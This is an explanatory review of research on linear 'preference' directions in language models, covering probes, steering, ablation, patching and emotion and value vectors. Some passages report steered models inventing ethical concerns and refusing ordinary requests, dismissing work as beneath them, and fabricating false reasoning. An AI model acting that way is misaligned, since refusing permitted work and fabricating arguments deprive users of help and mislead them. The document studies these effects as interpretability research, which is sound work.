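A reader of the text might predict the choice too, by noticing that the prompt praises cheese and the task mentions it. So Gilg and colleagues set two preferences against each other. In one design, the prompt expresses a liking or dislike for cheese, but the task is a math problem about cheese. In another, the prompt tells the model to love cheese and find math tedious, or the reverse. The prompt doesn't specify how much each preference should count, but the changes in readout correlated with the changes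 in choice at 0.86 and 0.88.

The smallest edit changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. For instance, one version of the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI, and the other finds them painfully dull. The researchers compared how much the readout of each of 50 tasks changed between the two versions. The task that matched the edited sentence changed most in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. By chance, this would be expected less than once in either set. In the other four comparisons on Gemma, according to the earlier report, the matching task changed second most, behind a similar task.

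These edits leave the task unchanged but change the text around it, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the edits don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. This matters because an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so a readout that follows an instruction doesn't necessarily come from the model's own evaluation. The conflict prompts are more convincing because the probe had to track how the model resolved the conflict. In one test with an evil persona, the preference vector's ranking of harmful and benign tasks also reversed, while the encoder's did not.

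### How many directions predict choices?

A probe's direction depends on the tasks used to train it. Gilg and colleagues dropped one source of tasks at a time, refitted the utilities from the remaining comparisons and retrained the probe. The new utilities correlated with the old ones at 0.931 to 0.990. The directions changed more, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.959 without BailBench, 0.830 without WildChat, 0.801 without STRESS-TEST, 0.748 without MATH and 0.705 without Alpaca.

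Two random directions in a space with 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.705 shows that these probes found related directions, even though the angle between them is about 45 degrees. Dropping BailBench had little effect, which suggests that the direction doesn't depend mainly on BailBench's harmful requests, although they made up only about a tenth of the training tasks.

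A probe's accuracy and direction also depend on the layer. A probe on Gemma's second layer already reaches a correlation of about 0.6 with utilities, and accuracy peaks near the middle of the network. From about layer 26 onward, the directions at different layers are largely similar, and a probe trained on one layer works on another. Directions from the early layers also predict utilities, but they are nearly at right angles to the later ones.

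To test whether other directions also carry this information, the researchers projected the preference vector out of the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. Unlike ablation, this doesn't change the model as it runs, so it tests only what a probe can still decode. After several rounds, new probes predicted almost as well as the first on new tasks from topics in the training data, but prediction on topics left out of training fell sharply after one round.

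Both can happen, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose two story tasks have utilities of 1.2 and 0.8, and two contract tasks have −0.8 and −1.2. One activation coordinate holds the utility, and another marks the topic, with 1 for stories and −1 for contracts. The first probe uses the utility coordinate and predicts perfectly. Once that coordinate is removed, the second probe can use only the topic marker, but its readouts of 1, 1, −1 and −1 still correlate with the utilities at 0.98. The second probe is useless on recipes, because the marker doesn't distinguish them from other unfamiliar topics. Gilg and colleagues likewise interpret their later directions as features tied to particular topics.

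In another test, the researchers used the first three directions to predict utilities under about 20 persona prompts. The preference vector had a median correlation of 0.58, and the second direction had 0.55. The third averaged about 0.50 on positive personas and those that value things for their own sake, but only 0.16 on prompts that explicitly invert the Assistant's preferences. The researchers conclude that preferences vary across personas along at least two dimensions. But part of the second direction's correlation could come from likes and dislikes that the personas share with the Assistant, which a direction can predict without tracking any change.

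A high correlation on familiar topics is not enough to match a factor to a direction. Many directions could correlate highly with the same factor, so finding two of them wouldn't show that there are two factors. A researcher should therefore compare candidate directions on new topics and in new contexts. It would also help to predict the option scores from two readouts together. If the second readout improves predictions in contexts left out of the fit, one factor may correspond to a plane in the activations rather than a line.

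*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tested a more literal version of the one-factor, one-direction idea. The requests put two of ten values in conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness in a request to remove a wasp nest without professional help. Each prompt stated which value should take priority. A judge model scored how well the response preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores was the outcome to predict.

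For each pair of values, they fitted a direction that predicts this outcome. They then compressed the directions into a single shared axis a and gave each value a loading λ on it. The direction for any pair is

w(i, j) = (λ(i) − λ(j)) · a

This formula also gives a direction for a pair left out of the fit. In five models, that direction ranked responses correctly 69–81% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Adding a second axis helped little in the two models where it was tested. With only one axis, responses to every pair are ranked along the same line, and the loadings determine the sign and size of the readout. An error in the loadings can therefore reverse a prediction. In a version fitted to fewer pairs, a single pair connected privacy to the other values, and the method reversed privacy's order relative to honesty and fairness.

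The axis worked best on conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy and less well on those between protective values such as honesty and privacy. It may mostly separate doing what the user wants from holding back, although it kept most of its predictive power after a direction for refusal was removed. Steering Qwen2.5-7B along directions built in this way moved the judged trade-off as intended for all eight pairs tested. The average swing was 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. Che and Wu estimated the loadings and the axis together from activations and judged responses, so a factor estimated from choices alone would be a more independent check.

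### Utilities computed from hidden states

Mazeika and colleagues trained their probes directly on the models' choices. The probes' accuracy on comparisons left out of training rose with layer depth and model size. In larger models, the probes nearly matched the ordinary Thurstonian fit.

The ordinary fit is the upper limit in this comparison. The comparison also needs a lower limit, which a text encoder would provide, because larger models represent the content of a text better. Larger models also have more coherent preferences, which makes any utilities easier to predict. Either trend could raise accuracy without a change in how the models represent value.

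Models' utilities also become more alike as the models get larger, so a probe may be using information that most large models share. To check this, a commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* suggested training two probes to predict model A's utilities, one on model A's activations and the other on model B's. If model A's activations work better, and model B's activations work better for predicting model B's utilities, the probes are using something specific to each model.

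### The valence-assent axis

Researchers can also find an evaluative direction without utilities. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) starts with 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The main model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, responded to each statement both by answering "A" for support or "B" for opposition and by giving a rating from 0 to 9.

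The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and applied principal component analysis. This method also found the main pattern in the utilities in the invented table of personas. Here the rows are statements and the columns are activation coordinates, so the first component is a direction in the activations. The researchers used 134 statements from 30 topics, with roughly equal numbers of supporting and opposing answers, to keep the component from reflecting an unbalanced sample.

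The directions from the two formats were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.761, so the analysis used that layer. The first component explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision. No other component had a correlation above 0.3. The second component seemed to reflect how strong the judgment was.

Lu and colleagues then compared this direction with two others. One came from asking the model whether each of 80 words was positive or negative, and the other from asking whether statements such as "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. For each comparison, they correlated the readouts on the same activations and also the vectors themselves. In the main model, the readouts correlated at 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth, but the vectors at only 0.556 and 0.640. Because the direction seems to combine how good something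 is with whether the model agrees, they call it the *valence-assent axis*. They repeated the comparison in seven other models:

| Model | Valence: readouts | Valence: vectors | Truth: readouts | Truth: vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
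| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |

The readouts can match more closely than the vectors because activations vary more along some directions than others. Suppose the activations in the letter task vary ten times as much along the truth direction as they do at right angles to it. A second direction with a cosine of 0.64 to the first then gets 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 units of variation from the truth direction and 0.77 from elsewhere, so the two readouts correlate at 0.99. But in a task with two possible answers, most of the variation along the truth direction is probably the difference between "right" and "wrong". The near-perfect correlation therefore shows that both directions separate the two answers, but it is weak evidence that they agree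 on finer distinctions.

The axis also follows the model's answers more closely than it follows the facts. In the smallest Qwen model, scores in the letter task separated the model's own "right" answers from its "wrong" ones almost perfectly, at 0.999 on a scale where chance is 0.5, but separated true from false statements at only 0.719. Scores separated the model's own answers better than true and false statements in seven of the eight models, all except Qwen2.5-72B.

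### Steering along the valence-assent axis

To test whether the axis affects judgments, Lu and colleagues added it to the activations at every token. They found the range of strengths over which average support for the statements rose steadily, then rescaled it to run from −1 to 1 for each model. The table gives the regression slopes of the response on steering strength. The sentiment task asked whether news headlines were positive or negative, with "M" and "N" as the answers in the two-choice format.

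| Model | Headlines, two choices | Headlines, 0–9 rating | Value statements, 0–9 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.552 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.537 | 0.696 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.776 | 0.821 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.704 | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.734 | 0.839 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.712 | 0.913 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.742 | 0.834 | 0.758 |

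All the slopes are positive and statistically significant. The effect on headlines matters most because the axis came from a different task with different answer letters, so a direction that only promoted the token "A" would not have moved the headline answers.

In a third task, the main model chose between two words in a neutral prompt, with the order balanced. Steering shifted its choices between positive and negative words, such as "correct" and "incorrect", with a slope of 0.795. It had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana", where the slope was 0.03. Both words were steered equally, so the effects should largely have canceled if the axis represented only the value of each option. The result fits better with a general tendency toward approval, which favors whichever word expresses it.

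Steering also changed the model's reasoning. In one task, the model had to explain its thinking before judging whether one word comes before another alphabetically. When steering pushed it toward the wrong answer, accuracy fell, and the model often invented reasons to support that answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by saying that "i" comes before "h". Each unit of steering toward the correct answer reduced the odds of such a consistent but false argument, relative to sound reasoning, about elevenfold. On 30 factual questions, all eight models also produced more of these arguments when pushed toward the wrong answer.

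On 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth," the main model argued for whichever side it was steered toward. The slope was 0.785 for its final answer and 0.467 for the stance of its reasoning. 66.7% of its arguments still counted as sound under the strongest steering toward opposition, but only 36.7% did under the strongest steering toward support.

These effects are broad, but they concern agreement with statements more than preference among options. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent and note that it may be only the main linear part of a more complex structure. The preference vector comes from a different point, when the model has read a task but has no question to answer about it. But it also separates true from false statements, so the two directions may overlap. Both groups used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a researcher could check in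 that model whether the two directions rank the same tasks similarly.

### A direction for confidence

A direction can respond to training on preferences without encoding how good an option is. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They built 300 conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for editing paragraphs, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They computed the axis by taking the average activations just after the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule and subtracting the average just before it. The axis also separates confident from unconfident answers to math problems.

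Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word from any list. When that word appeared in the model's own reply, it had the highest readout among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, which is close to chance. The readout didn't rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's prompt, and steering on an option's tokens there didn't make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable the word is. A researcher who measured only the replies might conclude instead that the axis encodes a preference for the word.

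## Does changing activity along the direction change the choices?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the preference vector affects choices by steering Gemma-3-27B while it chose between two tasks. In each trial, one task was the target. At layer 23, they added c times the preference vector to the activations at every token of the target and subtracted the same amount at every token of the other task. As before, c is a fraction of the activations' average length. They ran every pair in both orders and made each task the target in turn, so without steering the chance of choosing the target averages 0.5.

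Across 150 pairs, this chance rose from about 0.01 at c = −0.06 to about 0.99 at c = 0.06. These figures count only trials in which the model made a choice, but the model refused about as often as usual. Pushes of the same size along a random direction had no effect.

The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, so steering affects more than close choices. If the Assistant picks a benign task over a harmful one 99% of the time, their utilities differ by 4.6 in the Bradley-Terry model. Steering has to change that difference by 9.2 to make the Assistant pick the harmful task 99% of the time.

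Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the range of coefficients after seeing the results. The trial they used to pick layer 23, on 50 pairs, stopped at 0.05, and they added the 0.06 endpoint after inspecting the results for the main sample of 150 pairs. The two samples shared two pairs, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the trial. Choosing the range this way can make the effects at the endpoints look stronger than they would in a fresh sample, but it can't explain why the preference vector worked and a random direction did not.

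Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect, with a swing of 0.50 between the negative and positive coefficients. A weaker effect is expected, because if steering changes a task's utility by δ, steering both tasks in opposite directions changes the difference between their utilities by 2δ, while steering one changes it by only δ.

If δ were constant, steering a task up would also change the model's choices as much as steering it down. This was roughly true when at least one task was harmful. When both were benign, steering one down made the model avoid it completely at high coefficients, but steering one up left the choice close to even. Gilg and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks are already near the top of the scale, so steering them up has little effect. If so, option scores that a researcher re-estimates under steering would depend on how much the model already liked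 the steered options.

Subtracting the vector might also lower the model's preference for a benign task by making the task look objectionable. In nine long documents, Gilg and colleagues hid an ethical problem in a routine business request, such as an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. They also wrote a harmless version of each document. When they subtracted the vector on the harmless passage corresponding to the hidden problem, the model raised invented ethical concerns in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when they subtracted it on a neutral passage of similar length. The effect therefore depends on which passage is steered, as expected if the direction encodes an evaluation of that passage's content.

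### Where in the network steering works

Gilg and colleagues also steered at 20 layers, each time with a probe trained on that layer. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35, but prediction was best at layer 32.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the earlier report on the project, used a probe from layer 31, the best layer for prediction. On 300 pairs where the model was already undecided, steering shifted the choice by only about 17 percentage points, and the report called the causal evidence weak. A researcher who picks the layer by predictive accuracy could therefore conclude that a factor and a direction match poorly when they match well.

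A second experiment suggests why later layers respond less. Gilg and colleagues used *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the same pair of tasks in both orders, for example with a short story as Task A and a contract summary as Task B, and then the reverse. They copied the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn from the reversed run into the same place in the original run.

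Patching all layers at once flipped 56.9% of 9,611 choices. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 onward. Together with the steering results, this suggests that the model evaluates each task on the task's own tokens, gathers the result at the end-of-turn marker, and reads the choice from there before layer 35. A probe on the marker still predicts preferences in later layers, although editing the marker there no longer changes the choice.

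The researchers tentatively conclude that the marker holds both the position of the chosen task and its identity. In a smaller set of prompts, patching flipped 84% of choices. It still flipped 75% when they renamed the options "Task 1" and "Task 2", but only 31% when they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones.

But these two signals should often conflict. If the model prefers the story in either order, the pasted activations come from a run in which the story was Task B, but Task B in the receiving prompt is the contract. A signal for the position would switch the model's choice to the contract, while a signal for the story would leave it unchanged. The drop to 31% may instead mean that pasted activations work less well among unfamiliar content. The researchers also copied whole activations, so the experiment shows where the choice is represented but not whether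 the preference vector carries it. Copying only the component along the vector would test that.

### Why did steering fail on Qwen?

The probe predicted utilities better on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, but steering Qwen barely worked. Gilg and colleagues ran a pilot with 10 pairs and six layers, at a coefficient of 0.05.

| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 23 | 38 |
| Correlation of readouts with utilities | 0.874 | 0.946 |
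| Swing in choices under steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The other five layers of Qwen had swings between −0.05 and 0.03. Ten pairs are too few to distinguish a swing of 0.06 from zero, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

Gilg and colleagues raised the coefficient at layer 38 in steps up to 2.0, forty times the original value, and the swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady rise. This is evidence against the explanation that the original push was too weak. That explanation was plausible because some models need a stronger push than others. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, needed pushes about seven times larger on two Qwen3 models than on Llama-3.1-8B to get comparable changes in behavior.

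They suggest instead that the architecture is responsible. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many subnetworks. According to earlier work they cite, steering along a single direction has weaker effects on such models, and methods that account for the routing can restore control. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

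The choice of layers is a simpler possible explanation, and it is easy to check. Gemma has 62 layers, so its effective range of layers 17 to 26 lies 27% to 42% of the way through the network. On Qwen, the researchers tested layers at 25% and 50% of the depth but none in between. Testing the same depths on Gemma would have missed the peak and included layer 31, where the earlier report found its modest effect.

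The preference vector may also be the wrong direction to push along, even if it is the right one to read. As Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting a concept is seldom the best for steering it. They also cite a formula that converts one into the other:

a = Σ w

Here w contains the probe's weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and a is the direction in which the activations change with the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, multiplying the detector's weights of (1/9, 1) by Σ gives a multiple of (1, 1), the difference between liked and disliked tasks. Researchers could apply the same correction to Qwen's preference vector using the activations they already have.

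The correction might not be enough, because steering along the difference in means can also fail. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicts between instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference in means separated the cases best, but steering along it worked poorly and caused refusals and repetition. Steering along the average of four probes, one for each conflict, controlled the model much better. A failure to steer along one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information.

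### Removing the direction

Ablating the preference vector in Gemma rarely changed the model's choices, which seems at first to contradict the steering results. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the residual stream at every token, then compared the model's most common choice over three attempts with its most common choice before the removal. The two choices matched in 98–99% of pairs, even when the vector was removed at layer 23.

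New probes trained without the vector predicted well on familiar topics, so the model may hold the same information elsewhere. The measure is also coarse, because the most common choice would usually stay the same even if ablation weakened a preference from 95% to 70%. Refitting the utilities after ablation would reveal such changes.

The control result is harder to explain. Removing a random direction disturbed the choices more, with agreement between 75% and 96%, even though a random direction should have almost nothing to do with preferences. In a space with 5,376 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/√5376, or 1.4%, of an activation's length. Removing that component changed up to a quarter of the choices, although steering along a random direction with pushes of up to 6% had no effect on them.

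Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, and that removing a random direction disrupts some of them. But a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction the model uses, so removing it should hardly affect any of them. They also consider that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter. That would explain the 98–99% but not the larger disturbance from random directions.

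The ablations may differ in how much they remove. Transformer activations often have a few coordinates with very large values. The researchers rescaled all coordinates to the same variance before training the probe in the earlier version of the project. Undoing that rescaling leaves little weight on the coordinates that vary most. If they did the same here, the preference vector may largely avoid those coordinates, while a random direction includes them. Removing the random direction would then change the activations more. Ablation also affected every token, including instructions and special markers, whereas steering affected only the tasks.

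Researchers could test this explanation by removing random directions that account for as much of the activations as the preference vector does. They could also replace the component along each direction with its average value instead of zero, which would keep the activations closer to their normal range. For now, the result shows that Gemma can make nearly all the same choices without the preference vector, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

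### Emotion vectors and re-estimated scores

In the experiments described so far, researchers measured only the change in choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also computed new scores for the options, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers began by finding directions for 171 emotions, which they called *emotion vectors*, such as one for "blissful" and one for "hostile". For every emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics without using the emotion's name. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation in activations from emotionally neutral dialogues. They used no preference data to build the vectors, so any link between the vectors and the model's choices can't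 be explained by a probe fitting quirks of the utilities.

For the preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from solving proofs to helping with a cyberattack. They asked which of two activities the model would prefer and compared the scores it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. The 4,032 comparisons cover every pair in both orders. From the results they computed an Elo rating for each activity, as in chess. The usual Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry model in different units:

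P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(i) − R(j)) / 400))

An advantage of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, which corresponds to a difference of 2.3 in utility.

The researchers then asked how the model would feel about each activity and took readouts along the emotion vectors on the activity's tokens. Across the 64 activities, the readout for "blissful" correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71 and the readout for "hostile" at −0.74. Each therefore accounts for about half of the variance in the ratings. A few of the activities show how loose the relationship is:

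| Activity | Elo | Blissful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly admit being uncertain or wrong | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Be trusted with something important | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Format data into tables | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| Help defraud elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |

The model's favorite activity had a weak "blissful" readout, while boring work had a strong one despite its low rating.

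Sofroniew and colleagues split the activities into two groups of 32 and steered only one group, by adding an emotion vector on its tokens. They then repeated all the comparisons and computed new ratings. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

These numbers may understate the effect. In a standard Elo system, the winner gains the points that the loser loses, so the average rating stays fixed. If that holds here, when the steered half rises by 212 points, the unsteered half falls by 212, and the gap widens by 424. A steered activity that had been level with an unsteered one would win 92% of the time. With the "hostile" vector, the gap would be 606 points in the other direction, and the steered activity would win 3% of the time.

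They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. Steering along an emotion's vector changed the ratings more when that emotion's readout predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.85. If the vectors only reflected the content of the activities, there would be no reason to expect this correlation.

This experiment is one of the closest existing approaches to the steering test because it measures preferences from choices, steers only certain options, keeps others as anchors and estimates the scores again. But it covers only one context, the Assistant, so its ratings are not scores on a factor shared across contexts. The main result is also an average over the 32 steered activities. If steering raised them all by the same amount, the average would rise but their order relative to each other would not change.

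The 35 emotions are also not independent tests. When a language model rated how pleasant each emotion is, the ratings correlated at 0.76 with how well the emotion predicted preferences. Much of the 0.85 correlation could therefore come from the broad division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A correlation among the pleasant emotions alone would be more convincing.

The correlation between readouts and ratings was nearly the same across layers, but steering worked well only in the middle layers, much as in Gemma. The effect also doesn't seem to depend entirely on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) notes that the original study also shifted its own base model's preferences by steering along emotion vectors.

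### When stronger steering stops working

The steering predictions in an earlier section assumed that a given push adds a fixed amount to an option's utility. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured how far this holds on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each prompt they took two completions, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They tracked the log-odds between the two (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) as they increased the steering coefficient m.

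The log-odds first rose in a nearly straight line, then bent and flattened. The total probability the model gave to the two valid completions was highest close to m = 0 and fell as m moved further from 0 in either direction.

They explain both patterns with the idea that normal activations lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, inside the full space. A small push along a direction stays close to that surface. A large one produces activations that the later layers have never learned to process, and the model's output deteriorates. In their formula, the push competes with a decay term:

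log-odds = (α · m + β) · D(m) + b

The constant α measures how well the steering direction aligns with the concept, and β and b describe the model without steering. D(m) is close to 1 near the manifold and shrinks as the activations move away from it. For example, if α = 1, β = b = 0 and D(m) = 1/√(1 + m²/16), coefficients of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give log-odds of 0.97, 1.79, 2.83, 3.58 and 3.88. The effect nearly doubles when the coefficient rises from 1 to 2 but grows by less than a tenth when it rises from 8 to 16.

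Curves of this type explained more than 95% of the variance in most of their tests. This is good evidence for the shape but weaker evidence for the manifold, because the formula has up to nine adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves.

To compare steering effects with a factor, a researcher should use small coefficients and measure log-odds. Changes in probability can mislead because their size depends on the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. Sadeghi and Becker found a large difference of this kind when they steered models toward answering "unknown" to factual questions. The models abstained 18–44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2–5 points more often where they repeated the same wrong answer.

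The safe range of coefficients also depends on which tokens are steered. When Gilg and colleagues steered only the tokens of the two tasks, about 10% of responses were incoherent at a coefficient of 0.10. When they steered every token, 11% were incoherent at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. An automatic score may not reflect such failures. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, one setting had a success score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

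This matters for the emotion-vector experiment, in which Sofroniew and colleagues steered at a strength of 0.5, again as a fraction of the activations' average length. They also had the model describe activities while they steered on the description. At 0.3 with the "blissful" vector, the model called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity", so it still recognized the activity but viewed it differently. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and instead celebrated brightening someone's day.

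Some of the change in Elo ratings could therefore occur because steering erases the activity's content. If steering replaces an activity with something vaguely joyful, the model may prefer it for that reason. Pleasant emotions would then still raise ratings and unpleasant ones would lower them. Repeating the comparison of 35 emotions with steering at 0.3 or below would show how much of the 0.85 remains when the model still understands what it is choosing.

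### Does steering only make certain words likelier?

Steering could also change behavior without changing any evaluation, by raising the probability of particular words. At the end of a transformer, each possible next token t has a vector u(t), and its score is the product u(t) · x with the final activation x. If steering adds α · v to that activation, the score of token t changes by

α · u(t) · v

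If a direction happens to align with the vectors of agreeable words, increasing activity along it would make those words more likely, regardless of the model's preference for the request.

Sun and colleagues propose this explanation, which they call *lexical mediation*, for the effects of emotional steering. They used emotion vectors from three models to derive a valence axis, from unpleasant to pleasant, and an arousal axis, from calm to excited. Steering along these axes changed how often the models refused requests and how often they agreed with a user's stated opinion. Words that typically open a refusal and words that typically open a helpful answer lay in different regions of the plane formed by the two axes.

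Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the scores of 21 such words while the model wrote its answer. Refusals became much rarer, with or without steering, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect, so these words clearly matter for refusing. But the difference between the steered and unsteered refusal rates was larger with the scores frozen, which is hard to reconcile with steering working mainly through these words. The frozen scores might have included some of the steering's effect, if the researchers recorded them with steering on. They don't claim that steering works only through these words.

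The explanation fits the choice experiments less well. Sun and colleagues steered at every token, including those in the answer, so the push could directly affect the next word. Gilg and colleagues and Sofroniew and colleagues steered only on the tokens of the options, so any effect had to reach the answer through the model's own processing. Both groups also presented each pair in both orders, so a push toward one answer label, "A" or "B", would cancel out across the two orders.

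Open-ended steering gives another reason to doubt that the direction only promotes agreeable words. When Gilg and colleagues steered the Assistant at all tokens, it turned down ordinary requests at both extremes. It invented safety concerns under strong negative steering and dismissed the work as beneath it under strong positive steering. If the direction only promoted agreeable words, strong positive steering should have produced compliance.

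Steering might give an option's tokens pleasant associations, and the model might pick whichever option has more of them. This is a subtler version of the word explanation and is harder to rule out. To distinguish it from a change in evaluation, a researcher would need to show that steering still makes the model more likely to choose the steered option in a context where the model prefers unpleasant options.

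Ratings are more vulnerable to this problem than choices are. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering on a task's tokens had no noticeable effect on how the model rated that task. In two of three response formats, steering at the start of the model's turn or while it wrote the answer raised ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". Steering thus changed ratings only where it could act directly on the answer, but this experiment used layer 31, where steering on task tokens is weak anyway.

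## Do directions for named values and traits move questionnaire scores?

Besides the preference vector, researchers have built directions for named values, such as benevolence, and for traits, such as extraversion. After steering a model along one of these directions, they usually measure a respondent score instead of asking the model to choose between tasks.

A higher score after steering may mean that the factor behind a questionnaire moved, or only that the model now gives higher ratings. The factor model can be used to distinguish these cases. If steering raises the model's position on a factor by δ, its answer to each item should change by δ times the item's loading. For example, if three extraversion items have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.7, the last for an item about talking little, raising the factor by 2 should change the answers by 1.8, 1.2 and −1.4. If the model had only become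 more likely to agree, all three answers would rise. A change in the factor should also affect what the model writes and chooses outside the questionnaire.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle. Universalism, or concern for the welfare of all people and nature, is next to benevolence, or concern for the welfare of people one is close to. Power and achievement are opposite these two, because seeking status for oneself often conflicts with serving others. Self-direction and stimulation, which favor independence and novelty, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Hedonism is between stimulation and achievement.

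If a direction captures a value as the theory describes it, steering toward benevolence should raise universalism, lower power and have little effect on values a quarter of the way around the circle. This prediction goes somewhat beyond the theory, because the circle summarizes which values tend to go together across people and doesn't guarantee that raising one value in a single respondent will move the others in the same pattern. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues also note in *Steering Geometry* (2026) that human questionnaire data reproduce the circle only approximately.

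The standard scoring rule also creates some apparent opposition between values, because it subtracts the respondent's overall mean from each value's score. Suppose steering raises the three hedonism items by 2 points each and leaves the other 54 unchanged. The overall mean rises by 6/57, or about 0.11, so the hedonism score rises by 1.89 and every other value's score falls by 0.11. The results would support the circle only if scores for opposing values fell more than scores for neighboring ones.

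### Steering along value vectors

Han and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same direction when it expresses a value unprompted as when a prompt tells it to. They collected 26,334 real user questions related to Schwartz's values. The model answered each question once without a system prompt and once with one telling it to prioritize a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in average activations gave an *intrinsic* value vector for the unprompted answers and a *prompted* value vector for the prompted answers.

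They then steered Qwen2.5-7B along each vector at every token and gave it the Portrait Values Questionnaire. In a separate test, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the average rise in the steered value's score across all ten values. For the last two rows, they first removed from each vector whatever it shared with the other, so that the two were orthogonal.

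| Steering vector | Six-point ratings, English | Six-point ratings, five languages | Free-form answers, English | Free-form answers, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.74 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 2.21 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | 1.31 | 1.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A six-point scale spans 5 points, so the English gains of 1.86 and 2.44 are 37% and 49% of its range. The gains in free-form answers are only 10% and 11% of their scale's range. The prompted vector's gain is 31% larger than the other vector's on the ratings, but only 9% larger in free-form answers. Some of the effect may therefore be specific to giving ratings.

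Part of the effect could come from a general tendency to agree, since a model that rated every description "very much like me" would score high on whichever value the researchers steered. The questionnaire's usual scoring rule corrects for this by subtracting the average rating across all items. The reported scores appear to be raw ratings, though, because they reach 5.76 in one test and a corrected score can't exceed 5. The averages also cover only the steered value, so they don't show whether scores for the other nine values changed.

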